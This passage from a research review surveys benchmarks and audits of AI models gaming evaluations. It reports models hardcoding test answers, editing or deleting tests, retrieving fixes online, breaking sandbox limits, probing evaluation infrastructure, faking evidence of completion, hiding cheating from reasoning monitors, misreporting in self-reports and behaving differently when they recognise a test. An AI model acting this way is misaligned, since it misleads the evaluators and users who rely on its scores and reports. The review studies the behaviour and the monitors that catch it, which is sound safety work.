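In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the contest problems on three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 5.5, the mid-sized model, cheated most, passing 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%). Opus 5.5, the largest in the family, passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5, the smallest, passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes came from one-off tasks, of which Sonnet passed 43%, and every pass used a special case.

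Opus and Haiku may have had low rates for different reasons, but general weakness doesn't explain Haiku's, since it passed 57 of 60 original tasks. Sonnet's rate also complicates the Claude exception. In the original study, newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, but in Ghosh's test a much later Sonnet cheated often. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Ghosh used a different harness and allowed test editing.

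### Does a pass on an impossible task show an intention to cheat?

A pass proves that the program contradicts the specification. It doesn't prove that the model knew this, or that it meant to deceive anyone.

One of the loose prompts instructed the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but no program can do both. A model that chose the tests therefore broke one instruction to obey another. The strictest prompt provides better evidence because it specified which of the two to follow.

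Even then, a model that passes may have misread the task. One bug-fixing task was to replace the deprecated names of two database settings in Django, a web framework, with new ones. Code passed the altered test only if the deprecated setting took precedence when both old and new were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the requirement. An AI monitor accepted the explanation.

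Some cheating may also be an attempt to help. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the cheats in ImpossibleBench correct a wrong test. This breaks the instruction not to edit tests, but they argue that a developer might want the correction.

A model trying to deceive would probably hide what it had done. Ghosh asked the Claude models for a final report after each run, and in all 55 runs with an exploit, the model named the special case it had added. However, the request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know. Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case unprompted in any of 52 runs, but this is weak evidence of concealment because they mostly wrote no visible text during the task and the company's interface hid their reasoning.

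The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines motive with a small task in the same style. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly expected it to reject 7. The model could read the script that calculated its reward. It usually interpreted the bad test as a genuine mistake, yet it hardcoded the wrong answer more often when failing one test meant zero reward than when it would still receive five-sixths of the reward. This happened even when a rule forbade hardcoding. If the model were only confused about the task, the way the reward is calculated should not affect how often it hardcodes.

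In its written reasoning, the same model often planned to submit the honest program, then remarked that it wanted to pass. To test whether these remarks mattered, the researchers made the model write something else at that point and continue. Hardcoding fell by about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A remark about wanting to pass is therefore poor evidence of what caused the cheating.

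These doubts are about motive, but NIST's definition of evaluation cheating depends only on the evaluator's intent. The doubts therefore matter less when ImpossibleBench is used to count cheating in that sense than when its upward trend is taken to mean that stronger models are becoming more dishonest.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids impossible tasks because a model may treat an obviously broken assignment as something to repair. Its assignments look solvable, and each includes an opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but just noticing the pointer doesn't. Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, *CheatBench* counts most failed attempts to cheat.

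The overall rate, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On 69 matched examples, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues, as expected of weaker agents, but they also cheated less often after finding one. These results support an upward trend without relying on contradictory tests. However, they include only two older models, and the wide range among current models shows that much besides capability affects the rate.

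### EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues tested agents on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which models can mostly solve honestly. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. It could read or edit everything in the folder, so it could write the expected answers into its program, make the program read them from the test file, or change the tests. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

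Nine of the problems were ambiguous, either because the grader accepted only one of several correct answers or because a test case was wrong. The answer to one problem is a pair of numbers with a certain property. For one input, any positive integer paired with 1 is correct, but the grader accepts only 20250126 and 1, which a program that doesn't game the tests would almost never output.

The researchers first ran three companies' own coding agents. On the 145 unambiguous problems, the outcomes were:

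| Outcome (% of problems) | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Hardcoded test answers | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Modified the test file | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Deleted the test file | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Only hardcoding and modifying the tests count as reward hacking here. A heuristic solution is a partial method that works on many test cases, such as one that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for large ones. The researchers call this misaligned but not reward hacking, because it could be the model's best effort at a problem it can't solve. Excluding heuristic solutions lowers Claude Code's rate of gaming from about 23% to 2%.

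On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Each problem accounts for 11 percentage points, so the order of the agents means little. The jump from about 1% to between 22% and 44% is harder to attribute to chance. ImpossibleBench's contest problems come from the same source, yet GPT-5 cheated on around 0% of them and Sonnet 4 on around 5% when tools were available. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

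#### The trend among ten models

To compare more models, the researchers ran ten in the same open-source harness, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They measured capability as the share of the benchmark's problems that a model solved. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a clear outlier, with the most reward hacking on unambiguous problems, though o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than it did on ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking fell as capability rose on both kinds of problem. Across all companies, there was no significant trend over time.

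Anthropic's own tests, which use different problems, also show a decline. Its classifier flagged 14% of Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking and 1% of Sonnet 4.5's. ImpossibleBench and the Reward Hacking Benchmark found less gaming in later Claude models than in Sonnet 3.7. This decline is better supported than any other trend within one company's models, at least up to the 4.5 generation.

The cause is less clear. EvilGenie calculates its rate over all problems, including those a model solves honestly and so has no need to cheat on. In the table, Claude Code hardcoded answers on three problems and Codex on one, a threefold difference. But Claude Code failed to solve 84 problems honestly and Codex only 33, so among those problems the rates are 3.6% and 3.0%. The counts are tiny, but they show how a stronger model can appear more honest because there are fewer problems it can't solve honestly.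 Gabor and colleagues accept that gaming may be moving to harder tasks rather than disappearing, a shift that a fixed benchmark can't detect.

#### How the detectors compared

EvilGenie also tested three ways of detecting reward hacking automatically, with human reviewers settling the flagged cases.

The first was the held-out tests. A program that contains only the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail at least one hidden one. Across the three companies' agents, 14 submissions did this, of which seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. On unambiguous problems, only two of nine such submissions were reward hacks. The hidden tests also missed cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test. Two of its three attempts at hardcoding failed even the visible tests, so a search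 limited to programs that passed those tests would have missed those two.

Checking for changes to the test files caught tampering but also flagged what looked like routine cleanup. Gemini deleted the test files on five unambiguous problems after its programs had passed, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. In another run it edited the test script, although its submitted program was correct under the original script.

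The best detector was an AI judge that read the problem and the final program. The researchers tested seven models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they had confirmed as positive cases. On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Its overall false-positive rate was about 1%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge could not see.

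Twelve cases are too few to rank the good judges. Human reviewers also didn't read most of the submissions that no detector flagged, so they may have missed some gaming. Contest programs are also short, and gaming may be harder to catch in larger tasks. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger bug-fixing tasks.

### SpecBench

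Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, made held-out tests the whole measure. Their 30 tasks require an agent to build a complete piece of software, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and a set of tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time. A hidden set combines the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test would use all three in one query. The reward hacking gap is

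Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

The study ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several Chinese models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and used the visible score to choose which version to keep or develop. The study measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is an odd choice for a study of programming.

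Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps on average, but no model's gap was zero. The gap also grew with the size of the software, measured by the lines of code in a reference solution. The paper's summary says it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The main text says 27 points at the 90th percentile, which describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

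#### Gaming or incompetence?

When all models pass nearly every visible test, the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates is close to the share of hidden tests they fail. A smaller gap in stronger models may therefore only mean that they are better at harder tests. Suppose a weak model and a strong one each pass 98% of the visible tests without gaming anything. The weak model passes 50% of the hidden tests because it can't get its features to work together, while the strong one passes 85%, so their gaps are 48 and 13 points.

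Zhao and colleagues read the gap as gaming because the hidden tests add no new requirements. The specification says that people will use the features in combination, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so a program that met the specification would too. They argue that an agent that passes only the visible tests has optimised its score beyond its real compliance. This is a good argument that the visible score is misleading, but it doesn't explain why the program fell short, since an honest programmer can also fail to meet a clear and achievable specification.

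Some of the gaps come from gaming. Codex, asked to build a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each program in the table and printed the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

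But the researchers inspected the generated programs and found that such deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation, where each feature works alone but the features don't share the information they need. For this reason, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. They say this failure results from optimising the separate checks and is not deliberate reward hacking.

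The researchers added tests of combined features, which should have fixed the problem if the visible tests had steered a capable agent away from a proper design. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points, which fits their explanation. But the gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks, which they attribute to combinations that are hard to build.

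Zhao and colleagues also applied SpecBench to a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project, using a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs, which its developers' tests did not cover. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the omission from the tests explains it just as well. EleutherAI had the same problem in its experiments, where many programs that passed a weak checker and failed a strict one were honest attempts with bugs.

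An earlier version of the SpecBench study offers better evidence that optimisation contributes to a gap. Agents tried to speed up small GPU programs, and the researchers measured each program's speed both alone and inside a full training run. The share of tasks with improved speed alone exceeded the share with improved speed in the training run by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 of the search and 57.8 points at step 100. The models' abilities did not change during the search, so incompetence alone can't explain the growth. But the gap could grow without any model attempting an exploit, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will favour versions that happen to suit the measure, as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

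On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps because they produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation than stronger models. The benchmark's downward trend therefore reflects, at least in large part, stronger models' greater skill at building software. It is weak evidence that stronger models game less, and it does little to contradict the upward trend in ImpossibleBench.

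## What do audits of real capability evaluations show?

The benchmarks described so far deliberately give models opportunities to cheat, or set tasks that no honest program can pass. Most evaluations aim only to measure what a model can do, and any loopholes are accidental. Evaluators can look for gaming in these tests by auditing the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did in each run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the coding-tool company Cursor, and METR published findings from such audits in 2026.

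### Rule-breaking on cybersecurity tasks

In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment, by taking offensive steps such as exploiting a security weakness. The rules limit what the model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking those limits to reach the goal by a shortcut. Like NIST's definition, this one doesn't require intent to deceive. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

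An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI gives no figure for either kind of error, but it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. They are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

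The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts by all five models: in 14.1% of all runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suggests that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. The rates fit this view, since OpenAI's newest model falls between its two predecessors and the more capable of the two Claude models cheated less. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about ±3 percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences among OpenAI's models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. But five models released within months of one another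 cover a narrow range of capability, so the audit could easily have missed a gradual trend.

Unlike ImpossibleBench's rates, these include failed attempts, so they are less likely to understate how often a weak model tries to cheat. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, so the rates don't mean that the published scores are inflated. To AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those scores.

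The models searched the web for solutions, probed the evaluation software for answers, and attacked systems other than the target, including the machine they were running on. Some tried several methods in one run. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their test environment.

The most serious case came from a task that, like those in ImpossibleBench, had no honest solution. AISI had made it impossible by accident. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

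#### Self-reports and written reasoning

AISI also tested two easier ways to find cheating: asking the model and reading its reasoning. When asked about prohibited or suspicious actions, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

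Ghosh's Claude models, by contrast, always disclosed their special cases when asked for a final report. But a special case is visible in the program the model submits, and the model can describe it without judging whether it broke a rule. To answer AISI's question, the models had to make that judgment. Self-reports may therefore work better when models are asked what they did than when they are asked whether they cheated.

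Models' written reasoning also did not always reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cases, because the model itself determines when to write any. Some models took an action after considering in their reasoning whether it would be cheating. In one case, Sol's reasoning raised the possibility that a planned step would break the rules, and Sol then switched to a different prohibited step.

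Reading the reasoning can still catch much of the cheating, since by the same figures about 60% of Sol's cases left some sign in it. But detection rates will differ between models for reasons unrelated to their honesty. A monitor that relies on reasoning would miss most of Opus 4.7's cheating and make that model look better than Sol.

### Looking up the fix in coding tests

AISI's study measures how often models try to cheat, and Cursor's also shows how much cheating can change a score. Jain describes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum reasoning effort, on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read each task and transcript without knowing whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

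In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later project history left in the task files. Cursor used older copies of the tasks, and the benchmark's maintainers have since removed this history.

Cursor then sealed the harness by removing the later history and blocking the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model passed the audited runs at the same 87.1% rate, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its original score. Sealing the harness removed only 14 points, so the model could still solve most of the tasks for which it had retrieved fixes, or enough others to make up for them. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they blocked GitHub for another model.

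The fall in score may overstate cheating, because blocking the internet also prevents honest uses such as reading documentation. But the score in a sealed harness may still be too high, because the model can recall fixes from training.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test that covers several programming languages. These are the results at the highest reasoning effort listed for each model, with gaps calculated before rounding:

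| Model | Standard harness (%) | Sealed harness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, and the Claude results support this. From Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the sealed score rose by 6 points and the gap grew from almost nothing to 9 points. Solving more tasks honestly can't explain the larger gap, because it leaves a model less to gain from looking up answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point in the sealed harness, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1.

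The other models fit the pattern less well. Jain notes that the GPT models don't show the same escalation. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, has the lowest sealed score in the table but the second-largest gap. On SWE-Bench Pro its score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. A weaker model has more to gain from retrieval, which may explain part of this. But Opus 4.6's sealed Multilingual score was only a few points higher than Composer's, and it gained almost nothing from open access. How each company trained its model seems a likelier explanation. Poolside and the Qwen Team both saw coding agents learn to retrieve fixes during RL.

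Reasoning effort also affected the gap within a single model. GPT-5.5's gap on the Multilingual test rose from 1.1 points at medium effort to 2.6 at high and 3.4 at the highest setting. Opus 4.8's gap was 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum. More effort may give a model more opportunity to search. Attempts to cheat also increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

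Cursor is not a neutral auditor, because it sells one of the models in the comparison and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, over public ones. But it reported the worst SWE-Bench Pro result for its own model and says it doesn't consider Composer's standard score on that test reliable. Another weakness is that Jain describes no check of the AI auditor against human reviewers. The sealed rerun confirms that access to the answers raised scores, but it can't confirm the 63% figure.

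### Cheating on long tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating in METR's tests. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and covers the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had at the time. The main figure on cheating is in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which reports that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

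This 16% is a share of successful runs, so it can't be compared directly with AISI's rates, which cover all runs. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, succeeding honestly on 21 and by cheating on 4. Cheating accounts for 4 of its 25 successes, or 16%. If a better model succeeds honestly on 46 and still cheats on 4, the share falls to 8%, although it cheated just as often. A model that rarely succeeds honestly can also have a high share of cheating among its successes while cheating in few of its runs.

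The figure also can't show whether stronger models cheat more, because it combines different models. METR acknowledges it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It let the companies redact information or withdraw without public notice, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

METR also collected 44 incidents of agents overstepping their tasks or deceiving people, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running. Another faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished. A third saw the correct answer by accident, then widened the margin of error on its estimate so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. Disguising an answer this way makes statistical detection harder. The incidents came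 from company reports as well as METR's tests, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

#### How cheating changes a time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, on which the model would succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates most task lengths by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

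P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(log₂ h - log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and a is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability.

METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. It normally counts cheating attempts as failures. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

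A simplified example shows why the treatment of these runs matters so much. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. In ten runs on eight-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in six, cheats in two and fails honestly in two. The table gives the horizon from a curve through these two success rates, alongside METR's estimates for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on eight-hour tasks (example) | Time horizon (example) | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) |
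|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 13 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 75% | 64 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 80% | 280 hours | More than 270 hours |

In the example, reclassifying just two runs increases the estimate more than twentyfold. With a higher success rate on long tasks, the curve falls more slowly and doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task in the data. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of task length adds more hours than the last. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so the two larger figures for Sol are extrapolations.

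Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly as often in those runs as in the others. If models tend to cheat after getting stuck, as Gui found, this assumption makes the estimate too high. Counting the runs as failures probably makes it too low, because the Cursor results show that a model can cheat on tasks it could have solved. Sol's honest time horizon may therefore lie between these two estimates, but METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

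Cheating had a much smaller effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR estimated its time horizon at 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written article by Smith. The estimates differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a large systematic error in the human times could also change a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

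This growth doesn't mean that Sol cheated ten times as often. In AISI's tests, Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4. When a model can do most of the available tasks, its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest ones, where a few runs can greatly change the estimate. The same gaming rate can therefore distort a capability estimate more when the model is stronger.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

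### Newer models

Few similar audits have followed those above, and figures for newer models come mostly from tests designed to provoke gaming. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not report a cheating rate. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own.

METR updated its time horizons in November with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR had already found that agents routinely overstepped or deceived when tasks were hard. Reviewing transcripts is therefore likely to remain important.

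Developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, give mixed evidence on whether gaming is increasing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates were low. This category is broader than gaming because it includes any action the user had not asked for.

Anthropic's tests show a decrease between two models from earlier in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's findings, gives these rates:

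| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Claude Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview gamed less in all four conditions. Rates were also lower when the models were told not to hack, except on Opus 4.6's computer-use tasks, where the rate was higher. Three of Mythos Preview's four rates are higher than the 7.8% that AISI found, as expected when every task is impossible.

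Among the autumn models, Claude Fable 5.2 had unusually low cheating rates in early tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark with planted shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on CheatBench and 2.8% on Ghosh's impossible contest problems, so the choice of test can affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model.

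The low rate may also depend on Fable 5.2 recognising the test. peralice took one task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with a known flaw. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

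Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the share of test transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice it made: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

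METR had raised a related concern in its evaluation of Sol, writing that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect more dangerous tendencies.

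## Why do the studies disagree about the trend?

Some of the studies found more gaming in stronger models, some found less, and some found no trend. They also measured different things:

| Study | What counts as gaming | Denominator | Stand-in for capability | Trend as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | True reward falls while the proxy rises | Nine flawed rewards | Network size, training time, finer control, less noise | Up in five of nine |
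| Gao and colleagues | Gap between proxy and gold scores | Average over answers | Number of parameters | Little change |
| Beigi and colleagues | Passing flawed tests, failing complete ones | All solutions | Number of parameters | Up |
| Thaman | Any exploit in the logs | All scored attempts | Success rate | Weak relationship |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing an impossible task | All impossible tasks | Score on the original tasks | Up, except among Claude models |
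| Phan and colleagues | Attempts to cheat | 69 matched examples | Newer against older models | Up |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hardcoding answers or changing tests | All problems | Share of problems solved | Down among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Tests, not runs | MMLU score | Down |
| AISI | Attempts to break the rules | All runs | Five recent models | No clear trend |
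| Jain | Score lost in a sealed harness | All tasks | Newer versions of a model | Up for Claude, not for GPT |

These results can conflict even if every study is accurate, because capability affects gaming in two opposite ways.

### Failing, finding and using

Suppose that a model games a task only if its honest attempt fails, it finds an exploit, and it uses what it has found. Then

gaming rate = f × d × u

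where f is the chance that the honest attempt fails, d is the chance that the model then finds an exploit, and u is the chance that it uses an exploit it has found. A more capable model has a lower f and a higher d. Training shapes u, as the large gap between the two DeepSeek models suggests.

In this invented example, a weak and a strong model are equally willing to use exploits. The last row assumes that every exploit works.

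| | Weak, easy tasks | Strong, easy tasks | Weak, hard tasks | Strong, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt fails (f) | 40% | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Finds an exploit (d) | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Uses it (u) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gaming rate, all runs | 2% | 1.5% | 4.75% | 15% |
| Gamed share of passes | 3.2% | 1.6% | 49% | 23% |

The strong model finds exploits six times as often as the weak model. On easy tasks it fails only an eighth as often, so it games less. On hard tasks it fails about half as often, so it games more. If both models are equally likely to use an exploit they have found, gaming rises with capability whenever the rate of finding exploits grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

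On an impossible task, f is 100% for every model, and the same two models would have gaming rates of 5% and 30%. This helps explain the upward trend on ImpossibleBench. EvilGenie's problems are mostly solvable, and its test answers sit in the agent's own folder, so even a weak model can easily find an exploit. Differences in f should therefore matter more on EvilGenie. Stronger models should game less there, even if the same models show the upward trend on ImpossibleBench.

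The choice of denominator can also reverse the trend. On the hard tasks in the example, the strong model games three times as many runs as the weak one, but gaming makes up a smaller share of its passes.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of f and d separately. They planted exploits in text games and gave each model a simulated file system that recorded any use of the exploits. In one experiment, they made three games harder for five models by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding puzzle more. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games, as expected if f is rising. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough.

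In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same but varied how hard the file containing the answer was to find, using six levels. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted in a crowded set of folders. Hack rates fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and never otherwise. The two models may have taken the directions as permission, since the prompt didn't forbid reading files.

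Harder tasks don't always raise the measured rate. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on two sets of programming problems, and every model had a lower hacking rate on LeetCode, the harder set, than on HumanEval. They suggest that hacks are harder to carry out on difficult problems. For studies that count only successful gaming, the formula should therefore include a fourth term, the chance that the exploit works, which probably also rises with capability.

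### Models that game tasks they could solve

Some evidence supports the assumption that models turn to exploits only after honest work fails. Gui found that cheating usually began after an honest effort had stalled. A post from early 2025, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, describes a similar case from METR's tests. OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After several failures, it made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, to simulate training. The post does not establish how often models hack tasks they could have solved.

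Later studies found clear cases of models gaming tasks they could have solved honestly or had not yet tried to solve. o3 had copied its answers from the grader's index, but when Thaman removed the index, the same agent solved the task honestly. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the files for hints before guessing. On EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues saw Claude Code sometimes hardcode a few test answers before attempting a proper solution. Jain's results also imply that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes it could have worked out.

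To allow for this, let v be the chance that a model uses an exploit on a task it would have solved honestly. If the model is equally likely to find exploits on such tasks, the formula becomes

gaming rate = d × (f × u + (1 − f) × v)

If v is 10% for both models in the example, the gaming rates on easy tasks become 2.6% for the weak model and 7.2% for the strong one, so gaming rises with capability instead of falling. Any v above about 1% reverses the trend, because the strong model finds so many exploits on tasks it doesn't need to game. If gaming on easy tasks really fell among Anthropic's models, then either they rarely take shortcuts they don't need, or their newer training has made them less willing to use exploits at all.

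### What else differs between the models

Companies train their models differently, so u and v vary between developers. If training cut the strong model's u from 50% to 10%, its gaming rate on hard tasks in the original example would be 3%, below the weak model's.

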